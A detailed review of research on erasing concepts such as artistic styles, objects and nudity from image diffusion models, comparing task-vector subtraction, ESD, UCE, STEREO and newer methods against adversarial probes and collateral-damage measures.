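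A developer could test for a stereotype with non-synthetic examples, such as real conversations in which users complained that an assistant had agreed with them too easily. Even a few dozen would help, since the developer would use them only to check the edit, not to produce it. The edited model should disagree more often in those conversations but still agree when the user is right.

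## Subtracting a visual concept from Stable Diffusion with a task vector

Task arithmetic can also remove concepts from image generators. In *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pictures of a concept, such as Van Gogh's style or a French horn, and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. They wanted the concept to stay erased whatever the user typed, which they thought methods such as ESD could not achieve.

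### Erasure that holds only near the name

Pham and colleagues argue that an edit trained on a concept's name blocks the concept only for inputs close to that name. They searched for other embeddings that would make the model paint in Van Gogh's style, and measured how similar each one was to the embedding of "Van Gogh". In the unedited model, embeddings over a wide range of similarities produced the style, and the search began to fail only at great distances from the name. After ESD had erased "Van Gogh", the name and nearby embeddings no longer produced the style, but embeddings further away did.

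They suspect this happens because ESD's training objective contains the name. Their evidence is a set of example pictures for one artist, but later findings are consistent with it. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), which introduced the SEE benchmark, tested erasure with 5,056 ordinary text prompts and found that existing methods struggled to erase anything beyond the target's close neighbours. Li and colleagues found much the same with words related to "nudity".

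### Training on pictures without a caption

The method has three steps:

1. The developer collects 30 pictures of the concept. Fifteen are real ones from Google Images, and the unedited model generates the other 15 from a prompt such as "a painting in the style of Van Gogh".
2. A copy of the noise-predicting network trains on these pictures for 1,000 steps, with an empty string as the caption every time.
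3. As in the GPT-2 experiment, the program computes the task vector τ and subtracts it at edit strength λ, which gives the weights θ₀ − λτ.

The training in step 2 shrinks

‖ noise − ε(xₜ, ∅, t) ‖²

where ∅ is the empty caption. If the captions said "Van Gogh", the network could lower its error by strengthening its response to those words, and subtracting the change would mostly weaken that response. With an empty caption there are no words to respond to. The network has to become more inclined to paint like Van Gogh when nothing in the prompt asks for it, and subtraction should reduce that inclination.

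This encourages an edit that ignores the prompt but does not guarantee one. The empty caption is itself an input, so the network might learn to paint like Van Gogh mainly when the caption is empty. Classifier-free guidance makes this a real risk, because it pushes each step away from the unprompted prediction. Suppose that at some point in the picture the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh", and that higher numbers mean more of his style:

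| Effect of the edit | Without a prompt | With "Van Gogh" | After guidance at scale 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.45 |
| Lowers both predictions by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.35 |
| Lowers the prompted one only half as much | 0.1 | 0.45 | 2.725 |

In the last row, both predictions have moved away from Van Gogh's style, but the guided picture has moved towards it. At this guidance scale, the prompted prediction must fall at least 87% as much as the unprompted one for the edit to help. Even when both fall equally, guidance does not enlarge the effect of subtraction, whereas it enlarges the effect of ESD. This may be one reason subtraction needs a high edit strength.

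Pham and Gandikota, who each led the work on one of the two methods, later collaborated on *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025). The paper distinguishes edits that interfere with the model's guidance from edits that make the concept less likely even without a prompt. ESD's training target fits the first type and the empty caption is meant to achieve the second, though an edit could do some of both.

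Unlike ESD, the method needs pictures as well as a name. These few behaviour examples determine what the developer subtracts. If half of the Van Goghs show wheat fields, the task vector will partly encode wheat fields as well as his brushwork. A second fine-tuning on other painters' wheat fields might cancel that part, as contrastive weight arithmetic does in language models. For violence, the 30 pictures would have to represent riots, gunfights and every other kind of violence the developer wants to remove.

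### The simplest input that brings the concept back

To compare edits, Pham and colleagues needed a definition of safety that did not depend on a list of prompts. Let G(p) be the picture that the model generates from input p, and U the set of unwanted pictures. One option is the average risk,

P( G(p) ∈ U ) for p drawn from the prompts that people use

but nobody knows that distribution in advance, and attackers will change their prompts once they have seen the edited model. Another is the worst case over a fixed list C,

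max over p in C of P( G(p) ∈ U )

which is roughly what most erasure methods try to lower. It promises nothing about prompts outside C.

They settle on a criterion they call unconditional safety. Inputs are sorted by complexity, with D_L standing for all inputs of complexity L. The model's safety is then

the smallest L for which max over p in D_L of P( G(p) ∈ U ) > ε

where ε is the highest probability that the developer will tolerate. In words, it is the complexity of the simplest input that still produces the concept too often, and a higher value is better. For text, complexity can be the length of the prompt. For embeddings, it can be how finely an attacker has to specify each number.

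The criterion limits the complexity of inputs because Pham and colleagues suspect that, for some models, a long enough prompt can always produce the unwanted picture. If so, no edit to those models would pass a test that allowed every input, and it is more useful to compare edits by how much an attacker has to specify. This doesn't quite measure the attacker's effort, since a good search program may find a complicated input quickly, while a simple one may go unnoticed for years.

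### Searching a whole prompt space for zeros

Nobody can check every input to Stable Diffusion, so Pham and colleagues built a model small enough to search. It draws handwritten digits in the manner of MNIST, a standard collection of them, and its "prompt" is a list of eight numbers. They compared the original model with two edited versions that were meant to stop drawing zeros:

- For the fine-tuned version, they trained the model to draw the other nine digits when given the prompt for zero.
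- For the subtracted version, they trained a copy to draw only zeros, without using the prompt, and subtracted the weight change.

A classifier then identified the digits that each model drew when given their usual prompts.

| | Zeros recognised | Other digits recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 1.4% | 97.3% |
| Subtracted | 0.4% | 97.3% |

The two edits look almost equally good on this test, but they differed when the program tried prompts from all over the space. For complexity L, it allowed L equally spaced values in each of the eight dimensions, which gives L⁸ prompts: 6,561 for L = 3, 390,625 for L = 5 and 1,679,616 for L = 6. For each grid, the program recorded how often the most successful prompt produced a zero.

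Even on coarse grids, the original and fine-tuned models both produced zeros with substantial probability. With five values per dimension, some prompts made the fine-tuned model draw a zero with very high probability, although it had passed the ordinary test. The subtracted model did better on every grid, and with five or more values per dimension, the search gave a useful limit on that probability only for this model. A separate attack, which optimised the input instead of searching a grid, also recovered zeros from the original and fine-tuned models but not from the subtracted one.

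Classifier mistakes can inflate a maximum taken over so many prompts. If the classifier mistook another digit for a zero once in 100 pictures and the program drew two pictures per prompt, about 39 of the 390,625 prompts would score 100% by accident. But such mistakes would raise the figures for all three models, so they are unlikely to explain why the subtracted model scored lower.

The choice of baseline matters more. The fine-tuned model learned a new response to only one prompt, so it is unsurprising that other prompts still worked. Training on many points around the prompt for zero would have been a harder test for subtraction, and closer to later methods that train on varied or adversarial prompts. Digits are also easy to separate from one another, whereas a painter's style has much in common with other styles. The experiment supports the claim that name-based erasure can leave most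 of the input space untouched, but it provides less evidence about how well subtraction works in a large model.

The search itself cannot scale to a large model. A single token embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 dimensions, and allowing just two values per dimension would give more than 10^231 possible prompts.

### Setting the strength without knowing the prompt

In Stable Diffusion, a weak subtraction can stop the model from drawing a concept when the user types its name, but other inputs may still produce it. The developer therefore has to choose the subtraction strength, λ, without knowing what those inputs will be. Pham and colleagues use a validation set of 100 embeddings that all make the original model produce the concept, some close to its name and others far away. The variety matters because an edit that blocks one embedding tends to block its neighbours too, so testing 100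 similar embeddings would reveal little more than testing one.

For each candidate λ, the edited model generates one image from every embedding and one from the concept's name. CLIP scores how well each image matches the name, and the highest of the 101 scores is the model's Erasure Score. A lower score means that even the input that best evoked the concept produced less of it. The developer plots this score against performance on a control task and picks the λ with the trade-off that suits the application.

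Pham and colleagues tested how many embeddings the set needs. For each set size, they raised λ until the Erasure Score for Van Gogh fell below 0.24. With fewer than five embeddings, a low λ was enough, but an attack on the edited model still recovered the style. Larger sets needed a higher λ, and the edited model then resisted the attack better.

The validation set also has a weakness, since its embeddings come from the original model, while a real attacker would search the edited one. Pham and colleagues rely on the observation that inputs that work on one version often work on the other, and they also ran attacks after the edit. The set only helps to choose λ and the layers to edit, and doesn't affect the task vector.

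A more practical problem is that the Erasure Score uses only one picture per input. When Pham and colleagues erased ten kinds of object and prompted for each by name, a classifier still recognised the object in an average of 10.8% of pictures. This was down from 77.9% before the edit but well above ESD's 0.2%. For the French horn the figure was 26.1%, so with ε set at 10%, that model fails the paper's criterion on a two-word prompt. If a concept appears in 26% of pictures, a single picture will miss it about three times out of four, so using several pictures per input would make the score more reliable.

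### Omitting layers to limit the damage

The control task uses six concepts: art by Kilian Eng, art by Picasso, a garbage truck, a chain saw, Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. CLIP measures how well the edited model's pictures match each concept, and the average is the control score. Pham and colleagues call the need for a high λ a notable drawback of their method, because a λ high enough to make the model resist attacks can also degrade pictures of unrelated things.

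Their remedy is to leave parts of the network unedited. Stable Diffusion's network consists of blocks of layers, and the developer can set the task vector to zero in some of them:

θ₀ − λ · (m × τ)

where m is 1 for the weights in the chosen blocks and 0 elsewhere. Suppose that a task vector changes three blocks by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and that the last change mostly affects unrelated pictures. With m = (1, 1, 0) and λ = 2, the edit subtracts 0.8 and 0.4 from the first two blocks and leaves the third as it was. Trying another combination takes no further training, only a new set of test pictures.

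The best choice of blocks differed between concepts. In their examples, Pham and colleagues used the full task vector for Van Gogh and a reduced one for the French horn. For ESD, Gandikota and colleagues had chosen layers in advance, according to whether the target was a style or nudity. With a task vector, the developer can test the choice for each concept, though trying many combinations may lead to one that overfits the validation set.

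Six concepts are rather few for a control task. Their average score may hide severe damage to one of them, and none closely resembles the French horn, so damage to trumpets would go unnoticed. The list also includes the garbage truck and the chain saw, which are among the ten objects that Pham and colleagues erased. Unless they replaced each of these in the control list when erasing it, a successful edit would have lowered its own control score. CLIP is also not very sensitive to damage, as ESD's nudity edits showed.

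The choice of control task can change how much an edit appears to harm a model's other abilities. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), subtracting task vectors from image classifiers at λ = 0.5 lowered accuracy on the targeted task by 22.0 points. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points on ImageNet but by 4.2 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes. A developer who checked only ImageNet would have thought the edit had almost no effect on other tasks.

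A theorem in *Task Vector Bases* (2025) offers some reassurance about unrelated tasks. If the cosine between any two task vectors is at most ε in size (a different ε from the one in the safety criterion), subtracting one of them changes the error on another task by no more than an amount proportional to

C · ( 3/2 + ε )

where C is small because fine-tuning changes the weights only a little. The bracket is 1.5 when the vectors are at right angles and 2.5 when they may point the same way, so most of the protection comes from the small change in weights. That makes the theorem least helpful where robust erasure needs it, with a large λ. Removing many concepts adds further changes, and Pham and colleagues do not know how to avoid serious damage in that case.

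### A model that never saw the concept

The retrained reference suggests another goal, which Pham and colleagues call model innocence: the model should behave as if it had never seen an example of the unwanted concept. They object that innocence is impractical to check and that an innocent model may still be unsafe. In their example, an advanced model that understands both "safe for work" and negation might produce a picture that is not safe for work when a user asks for one, even though it has never seen any.

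This depends on more than learning what the words mean. Learning which pictures are safe for work gives a model something to avoid, but doesn't teach it what unsafe pictures look like. A model trained only on pictures of clothed people would have to infer what naked bodies look like from statues, swimwear or medical drawings, if its training data included them. The argument is stronger for concepts made of familiar parts. A model trained without pictures of children holding guns has probably still been trained on many pictures of children and of guns, and image generators are designed to combine concepts.

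Pham and colleagues argue this without testing it, but it would be easy to test on their digit model. A fourth version could be trained only on the digits from 1 to 9. The same grid search would then show whether some prompt could still make it draw a zero, perhaps by using the loop of a 6 or a 9 without its tail. If so, matching a model never trained on zeros would be too weak a goal for anyone who wanted no zeros at all.

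They also don't claim to reach the stricter goal of making it impossible to generate unwanted pictures. That would require a way to recognise all of them, including kinds that nobody has defined yet, and they leave this to future research.

### Task vectors and newer image models

Subtraction should be easier to apply to newer generators than ESD's original training target. ESD's formula uses the model's noise prediction, but FLUX instead predicts a velocity, the direction from noise to picture. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) gives a version of the formula for velocity. Subtraction needs only two sets of weights for the same network, whatever that network predicts. However, a task vector from Stable Diffusion 1.4 does not work on FLUX. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* points out that the subtracted change must come from the target model's own weights, so the developer has to fine-tune each new model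 separately.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of fine-tuning large image models, reduces the computing resources needed to make a task vector. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each matrix, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 3,000 by 3,000 numbers, a correction of rank 16 has 96,000 trainable numbers instead of nine million. The correction is the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, so it is a task vector, and a developer can subtract it by reversing its sign.

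*Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) adds weights instead of subtracting them. Suppressed concepts can return when people fine-tune a safe image model, so the paper trains a separate safety module and adds it after the other fine-tuning. This protects against accidental returns, but someone who wants the concept back can leave the module out.

*Unmerge* (2026) learns a forget vector directly, without a separately fine-tuned copy, so that the weights left after subtraction behave like those of a model retrained only on the data to be kept. But it needs both the items to forget and the items to retain, so the lack of a list of training examples would again be an obstacle for a concept like nudity.

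*Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) does have results on FLUX, though its vector is not a change in weights. At each step, the program compares the velocity for the target concept with the velocity for a substitute, and takes the difference d as the concept's direction. It then removes the part of the current velocity v that points along d. In its simplest form, such a projection is

v − ( vᵀd / ‖d‖² ) · d

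If v is (0.5, 0.4) and d is (1, 0), the result is (0, 0.4). The paper reports better erasure of nudity, styles and objects on FLUX than with existing methods. The developer needs no pictures or fine-tuning, but has to name the concept and a substitute. Users can skip the correction, as they can with Safe Latent Diffusion.

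## Seven image erasure methods under the same probes

Researchers who invent an erasure method usually also choose the tests for it, so figures from different papers are hard to compare. Lu and colleagues ran one set of probes on seven methods. They erased 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, each from its own copy of the model: ten kinds of object, such as golf balls and churches, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They compared these methods:

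- UCE, which calculates new cross-attention weights that redirect the concept's name
- RECE, which extends UCE to embeddings that bring the concept back
- ESD-x and ESD-u, which train the model to steer away from the name
- the negative task vector
- gradient ascent on generated pictures of the concept
- STEREO, which searches for prompts that bring the concept back and then fine-tunes the model to resist them

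The researchers made all the edited models themselves, often with different settings from the original papers. They trained ESD for 200 steps instead of 1,000, and made each task vector from 500 pictures instead of 30. They stopped gradient ascent after at most 60 steps, because longer training can ruin the model. Their appendix lists 200 fine-tuning steps for UCE, which has no training, so the description of the settings may contain a mistake.

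Some of the authors had helped to invent four of the seven methods: UCE, the two versions of ESD and the task vector. They therefore had a reason to favour these methods and probably knew best how to tune them. But gradient ascent and STEREO, which none of them had helped to invent, resisted the probes best overall, and UCE was among the weakest.

### Steering around a concept or making it unlikely

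If an edited model draws a beach when a user asks for a golf ball, it may have lost the concept, or it may only have stopped responding to the name. Lu and colleagues point out that diffusion models also draw coherent pictures from meaningless strings of letters, so a coherent picture without a golf ball doesn't show which has happened.

They propose two accounts of what an edit might do. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit changes how the prompt steers the picture but leaves the model's knowledge of the concept largely intact, so other inputs can still produce it. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes pictures of the concept unlikely under any prompt, so prompts for the concept produce pictures of something closely related instead.

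In classifier-free guidance, avoidance mainly changes how the prompt shifts the noise prediction. Destruction also changes the prediction the model makes without a prompt.

If a method works by avoidance, the concept should return when the model gets an unusual input or a visual hint, unrelated concepts should be damaged little, and the pictures that replace the concept should vary. If it works by destruction, the concept should not return, nearby concepts should be damaged more, and the model should keep drawing the same replacement.

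### Searching for an input

The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object, and the same percentage for concepts meant to stay. The unedited model scored about 78%.

| Method | Concept's name | Learned embedding | Adversarial prompt | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
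| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

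All seven methods appeared to work when the prompt was the concept's name. Lu and colleagues then ran automated searches for other inputs that would make the edited models generate the concept. One search learned a new text embedding, and another looked for adversarial prompts.

The methods differed sharply when probed with learned embeddings, which brought the object back in 71.2% of pictures after UCE, almost as often as the unedited model drew it, and in 65.9% after ESD-x. ESD-u looked slightly better than the task vector when the prompt was the object's name, but the learned embeddings recovered the object five times as often after ESD-u as after the task vector.

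The result for RECE depends heavily on the search method. Adversarial prompts recovered the object in only 7.2% of pictures, while learned embeddings recovered it in 58.2%. A researcher who tried only adversarial prompts would have ranked RECE above the task vector.

These percentages cover only the ten objects. For the three styles, Lu and colleagues used CLIP scores, which can differ from the classifier's results. With the name as the prompt, gradient ascent had the highest CLIP score of the seven methods, 24.3, compared with 20.9 for ESD-u, although the classifier recognised the object in only 0.6% of pictures. This would make sense if gradient ascent replaced each object with something similar, as the destruction account predicts, because a similar object can match the name fairly well without the classifier recognising it as the original.

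### Giving the model part of a picture

An edited model might also produce the concept when given part of a picture that contains it. In one probe, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of the 50 steps, and the edited model finished the picture.

After ten steps, recognition rose to 62.1% for UCE and 45.4% for RECE. STEREO had resisted both input searches, but its rate rose from 3.2% after five steps to 21.2% after ten. It was trained against adversarial text, and that training may not help when the image already contains a partly formed French horn. Gradient ascent and the task vector stayed at or below 6.1%.

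Some of this recovery comes from the original model. It may have set the layout by the tenth step, leaving the edited model only to sharpen the image. Since the original model started the pictures for every method, this affects the size of the rates more than the comparison between methods.

Another probe, inpainting, was much less informative. Lu and colleagues blanked out a square in the middle of a picture of the concept and had the edited model fill it in. The classifier then recognised the object in 61.7% to 69.1% of pictures, depending on the method, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model.

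These figures may overstate recovery, because the classifier was given the whole picture and the square covered only 19% of it. The classifier could probably recognise many garbage trucks even if the model had filled the square with plain grey. Lu and colleagues give no figure for a blank square, so the 61.7% for gradient ascent does not show that the model drew any part of the object.

CLIP scores for the square alone are a better test. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, the task vector 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. By this measure ESD-u did better than gradient ascent and the task vector, contrary to what the two accounts would predict. The model edited with a task vector could also fill in *The Starry Night* recognisably, even though it had resisted learned embeddings.

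### Adding noise along the way

If an edit only bends the path of generation away from a concept, random disturbances might push the picture back towards it. To test this, Lu and colleagues added extra noise after every step:

xₜ₋₁ = (result of the ordinary step) + η · noise

Here η sets the amount of noise and is unrelated to ESD's erasure strength. They made 24 versions of each picture with different amounts of noise and used CLIP to choose the one that best matched the concept.

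Recognition ranged from 1.1% for STEREO to 30.7% for ESD-x. In some cases the probe brought back a church after both input searches had failed, so it can find traces that they miss.

The number of attempts may account for part of the effect. If every ordinary picture after ESD-u had a 1.0% chance of showing the object, a set of 24 would include at least one picture of it 21% of the time, not far below the measured 27.7%. The same calculation for UCE gives 66%, well above the measured 21.9%, so the chances evidently aren't equal and independent. Comparing the probe with the best of 24 ordinary pictures would show how much the noise contributes.

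Lu and colleagues also tested ESD-u, ESD-x and UCE with standard ways of generating pictures that add a moderate amount of noise at each step. The object appeared in 13% to 21% of the pictures. Unless they chose the best of several pictures here as well, the low rates for the concept's name are partly due to the noise-free procedure used to measure them.

The paper's appendix sketches a proof that added noise gives the concept a nonzero chance of returning. The proof assumes that the edited model still contains traces of the concept, so it can't show whether an edit has removed them. That chance could also be far too small to matter.

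### Following the concept as it disappears

The last probe measures how the model's images change as the edit gets stronger. For four methods, Lu and colleagues generated 25 images per concept at each strength, converted them into CLIP embeddings and measured how far the average embedding had moved from the original model's.

With gradient ascent and the task vector, the distance grew roughly in proportion to edit strength, and the pictures often showed the same replacement. The distance levelled off with ESD-x and ESD-u, whose replacements were more varied, much like pictures made without a prompt. Both results fit the two accounts.

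The shape of the curves may have a simpler explanation. ESD trains towards a fixed target, so more training changes little once the model is close to it. Gradient ascent has no such target, and each increase in the edit strength λ moves the weights further. The curves could therefore differ in shape regardless of what the models had kept. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that avoidance can produce a consistent replacement. Redirecting "Grumpy Cat" to "cat" would presumably do so.

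Together, the probes suggest that ESD and UCE mostly steer generation away from a concept, while gradient ascent makes the concept unlikely. The task vector and STEREO fit neither description completely, since each resisted learned embeddings but failed against some form of visual context.

### Does thorough erasure have to cause damage?

The methods that best resisted learned embeddings also most reduced accuracy on unrelated concepts. Ranking the seven methods by recovery gives nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy on unrelated concepts, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Gradient ascent and STEREO cut this accuracy to about 52%.

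This pattern comes from seven methods, each tested at one strength. A weaker task vector would presumably do less damage and allow more recovery, so a fair comparison would vary the strength of every method. The pattern also depends on the probe. Against adversarial prompts, RECE had a recovery rate of 7.2% and an accuracy of 71.7% on unrelated concepts, both better than the task vector's results.

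Two methods from 2026 appear to escape the trade-off. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, present HiRM, which edits the text encoder and leaves the image network alone. With hᵢ for the encoder's final output for token i of the target prompt, and sᵢ for its output for a substitute, the training shrinks

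average over tokens of ‖hᵢ − sᵢ‖²

HiRM adjusts only the encoder's first block of layers, where earlier research had located visual attributes. Changing that block's output directly removed almost all nudity, but it also reduced the match between ordinary pictures and their prompts from 0.310 to 0.187 on CLIP. Using the encoder's final output as the target did much less harm. For nudity, which has no obvious substitute, HiRM subtracts the difference between prompts such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment".

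On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of objects drawn in many styles, the version of HiRM with a substitute kept the erased object out of 96.2% of pictures, and a classifier still recognised the other objects in 97.8%. ESD's figures were 92.2% and 55.8%.

These figures come from ordinary prompts, so they don't show that thorough erasure can be harmless. HiRM leaves the image network unchanged, so whatever that network learned about golf balls is still there, and HiRM must therefore be a form of avoidance. Lee and colleagues also tried two of Lu and colleagues' probes, completion and added noise, but not learned embeddings, the strongest probe in the original experiment. In a separate test, 19.0% of adversarial prompts for nudity still succeeded against the version of HiRM with a substitute, compared with 78.2% for the unedited model and 74.7% for ESD.

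However, a developer can reuse an edited text encoder in other image generators built on the same encoder. Putting one into FLUX cut the success rate of one set of adversarial nudity prompts from 88.4% to 37.9% with no further training. In a version of FLUX already edited with ESD, it cut the rate from 41.1% to 12.6%.

### Erasure that also holds without text

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) targets the knowledge that HiRM leaves in place. It pairs each picture of the concept with an edited copy without the concept. A Van Gogh landscape becomes a realistic view of the same scene, Taylor Swift's face becomes that of an invented woman, and a naked person gets clothes. The model then learns to turn a noisy version of the original picture into the edited copy.

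Let z be the original picture, z* its edited copy, and xₜ = az + b · noise the noisy version at step t, where a and b are known numbers. The target for the noise prediction is

( xₜ − az* ) / b

Suppose that at one point a is 0.8, b is 0.6, z is 0.5, z* is 0.2 and the noise is 0.1. Then xₜ is 0.46 and the target is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.6 = 0.5. A model that removes this much noise gets (0.46 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.2, the value in the edited copy.

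The training applies this target with both the picture's prompt and an empty prompt. Another term protects the rest of the model's output by keeping its predictions for the edited copies close to the original model's.

Xiang and colleagues tested the result with TINA+, a probe for recovering a concept through the image network without text. The table gives the percentage of cases in which TINA+ recovered the concept.

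| Model | Van Gogh | Taylor Swift | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 76 | 100 | 42.4 |
| ESD | 60 | 96 | 39.0 |
| STEREO | 46 | 94 | 47.5 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 6 | 0 |

STEREO withstood nearly all of the six text-based attacks in the same study, but the text-free probe recovered Taylor Swift almost every time and nudity slightly more often than from the unedited model. VisualErase withstood that probe and the text-based attacks nearly as well. Text-based attacks on the model with Taylor Swift erased appeared to succeed eight times, but Xiang and colleagues checked the images and judged all eight to be face detector errors.

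Training with the empty prompt accounted for most of the resistance to TINA+. The attack still recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases when training used only the picture's own prompt, but in 2% when it used only the empty prompt. Pham and colleagues had trained their task vectors with empty captions for a similar reason, and those vectors also resisted learned embeddings well.

The result warrants some caution because members of the same team developed both TINA+ and VisualErase, although they did not train the model on the probe's output. Zero in 50 cases is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

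The evidence on collateral damage is weaker. After VisualErase erased Van Gogh, FID on everyday captions was 14.7, close to the unedited model's 14.0, but STEREO scored 15.8 on the same test. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, STEREO reduced the model's accuracy on unrelated concepts by about a third. If the two versions of STEREO are comparable, damage of that size barely changes FID, so VisualErase's good score does not rule it out. Checking how well the model still draws Monets and Picassos would be more informative.

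VisualErase also needs far more than a name. It used 1,000 pairs of pictures for Van Gogh, 50 for Taylor Swift and 109 for nudity. The pairs avoid one difficulty with abstract concepts, since every picture has its own substitute. A developer could pair a riot with a peaceful crowd and a gunfight with a conversation. However, Xiang and colleagues tested nothing more abstract than nudity, and even then the model sometimes blurred the body instead of drawing clothes on it.

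### Ten ordinary objects and three kinds of input

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compare ESD, UCE and Receler, a method that trains against adversarial prompts. They erased the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which include airplanes and frogs, and used an object detector to count how often each one came back. The table gives the percentages.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
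| Concept's name | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Noise recovered from a picture, with no prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

Learned embeddings were much more effective when the search used the edited model itself, so the same edit gives more protection if a company keeps its edited weights private and attackers have only the original model. Receler resisted adversarial prompts because it had trained on them, but was much less successful against learned embeddings.

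In the last row, a program worked backwards from a picture of the object to the noise that would produce it, and the edited model then generated a picture from that noise. All three erasure methods failed almost completely. But the noise encodes one particular picture, so the model may mostly be reconstructing that picture. This is weaker evidence that the model can still draw the object than if it had drawn it from fresh noise.

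Weng and colleagues propose a remedy, IRECE, which finds the parts of the unfinished image that match the concept and replaces them with new noise. It lowered the rates in the last row to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. As with Safe Latent Diffusion, a user who runs the model can skip this step.

### Violent and disturbing content

None of the experiments above includes a concept such as violence. Lu and colleagues explicitly exclude it, M-ErasureBench covers only objects, and the HiRM and VisualErase studies test nothing more abstract than nudity.

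*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) includes abstract concepts. Its 33 targets are ten celebrities, ten artists, ten fictional characters and three kinds of unsafe content: nudity, violent content and disturbing content. A language model wrote about 10,000 prompts for each target. For violent content, it first listed aspects such as war, murder and bloodshed, then combined up to three of them in each prompt. Many prompts therefore describe violence without naming it, such as by depicting a city under bombardment.

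The results for the three kinds of unsafe content, averaged together, include these percentages:

| Method | Flagged as unsafe | Flagged with adversarial prompts | Related words still drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 64.7 | 79.6 | 60.9 |
| UCE | 60.3 | 78.0 | 57.1 |
| Redirection by fine-tuning | 43.8 | 58.8 | 45.3 |
| ESD | 34.3 | 47.6 | 12.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 33.9 | 50.6 | 54.1 |
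| Receler | 27.2 | 38.9 | 32.7 |

Every method left more than a quarter of the pictures from ordinary prompts unsafe. UCE had almost no effect on unsafe content, although it reduced the share of pictures showing a targeted celebrity to 0.1%. Nearly all requests for a celebrity use the person's name, and Moon and colleagues suspect that unsafe content is harder to erase because so many different words lead to it.

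The measured share of unsafe pictures also depends on the prompts. The unedited model's share was 33.9% on the I2P prompts, about half its share on the new ones. ESD's share was 18.9% on I2P and 34.3% on the new prompts. A developer who tested only on I2P could easily think that an edit left much less unsafe content than it does.

No method was best on every measure. Receler removed targets most effectively overall, but it was the worst at preserving the other things in the prompt. UCE did the least damage and was among the least effective at removing targets.

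The last column of the table is meant to measure collateral damage. For each target, Moon and colleagues took the 100 dictionary words closest to it according to CLIP and checked whether the edited model could still draw them. The measure works well for Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character. The unedited model drew a recognisable banana in eight of ten attempts, but after ESD erased Pikachu, it did so in only two.

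It is much harder to interpret for violence. If the words closest to "violent" include "brawl" or "massacre", the developer would want those removed, and ESD's drop from 60.9% to 12.4% would be partly a success, but removing words like "boxer" or "surgeon" would be damage. Someone would have to sort the words by hand, and people would disagree about some of them.

The count of unsafe pictures has a similar weakness, because Moon and colleagues used Q16 for all three kinds of content, and Q16 does not detect violence specifically. An edit that turned a bloody battle into a bloodless one would still count as a failure if Q16 flagged the result, and a gunfight that Q16 did not flag would count as a success.

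## Training without the concept as the standard of comparison

Probes measure how much of a concept an edited model can still produce, while a retrained reference shows how much the model would produce if it had never learned the concept. For nudity, the closest thing to such a reference is Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose makers filtered explicit pictures out of its training data. On the I2P prompts, the detector that Gandikota and colleagues used flagged 417 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4 before ESD and 134 after.

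ESD made nudity rarer than filtering the training data did. If the standard is a model retrained without the concept, ESD went too far, but a developer who wants as little nudity as possible is unlikely to consider that a failure.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 is a rough reference, though, because it differs from version 1.4 in more than its data. For example, it encodes prompts with a different network. Gandikota and colleagues point out that training is too expensive for anyone to trace a model's abilities to particular changes in the data. They write that the filtered model took 150,000 hours of processor time to train, but that figure may be for version 1.4, whose documentation they cite for it.

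### Why a filtered model still draws nudity

One explanation is that the filter missed some pictures. If 2% of five billion pictures were explicit and a filter caught 95% of those, five million explicit ones would remain, probably more than enough to learn from.

The other possibility, which underlies Pham and colleagues' objection to model innocence, is that the model combined what it learned from permitted training images, such as those of swimwear, statues and medical drawings. The detector also counts feet, armpits and bellies, which a filter for explicit pictures is not meant to remove.

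A better filter would fix the first problem, but fixing the second might mean removing every beach photograph. Gandikota and colleagues checked by hand for male genitals and found a reduction of only 60% in version 2.0. Beach photographs don't show genitals, so this suggests that missed pictures played some part, although the model could also have learned from statues and medical drawings.

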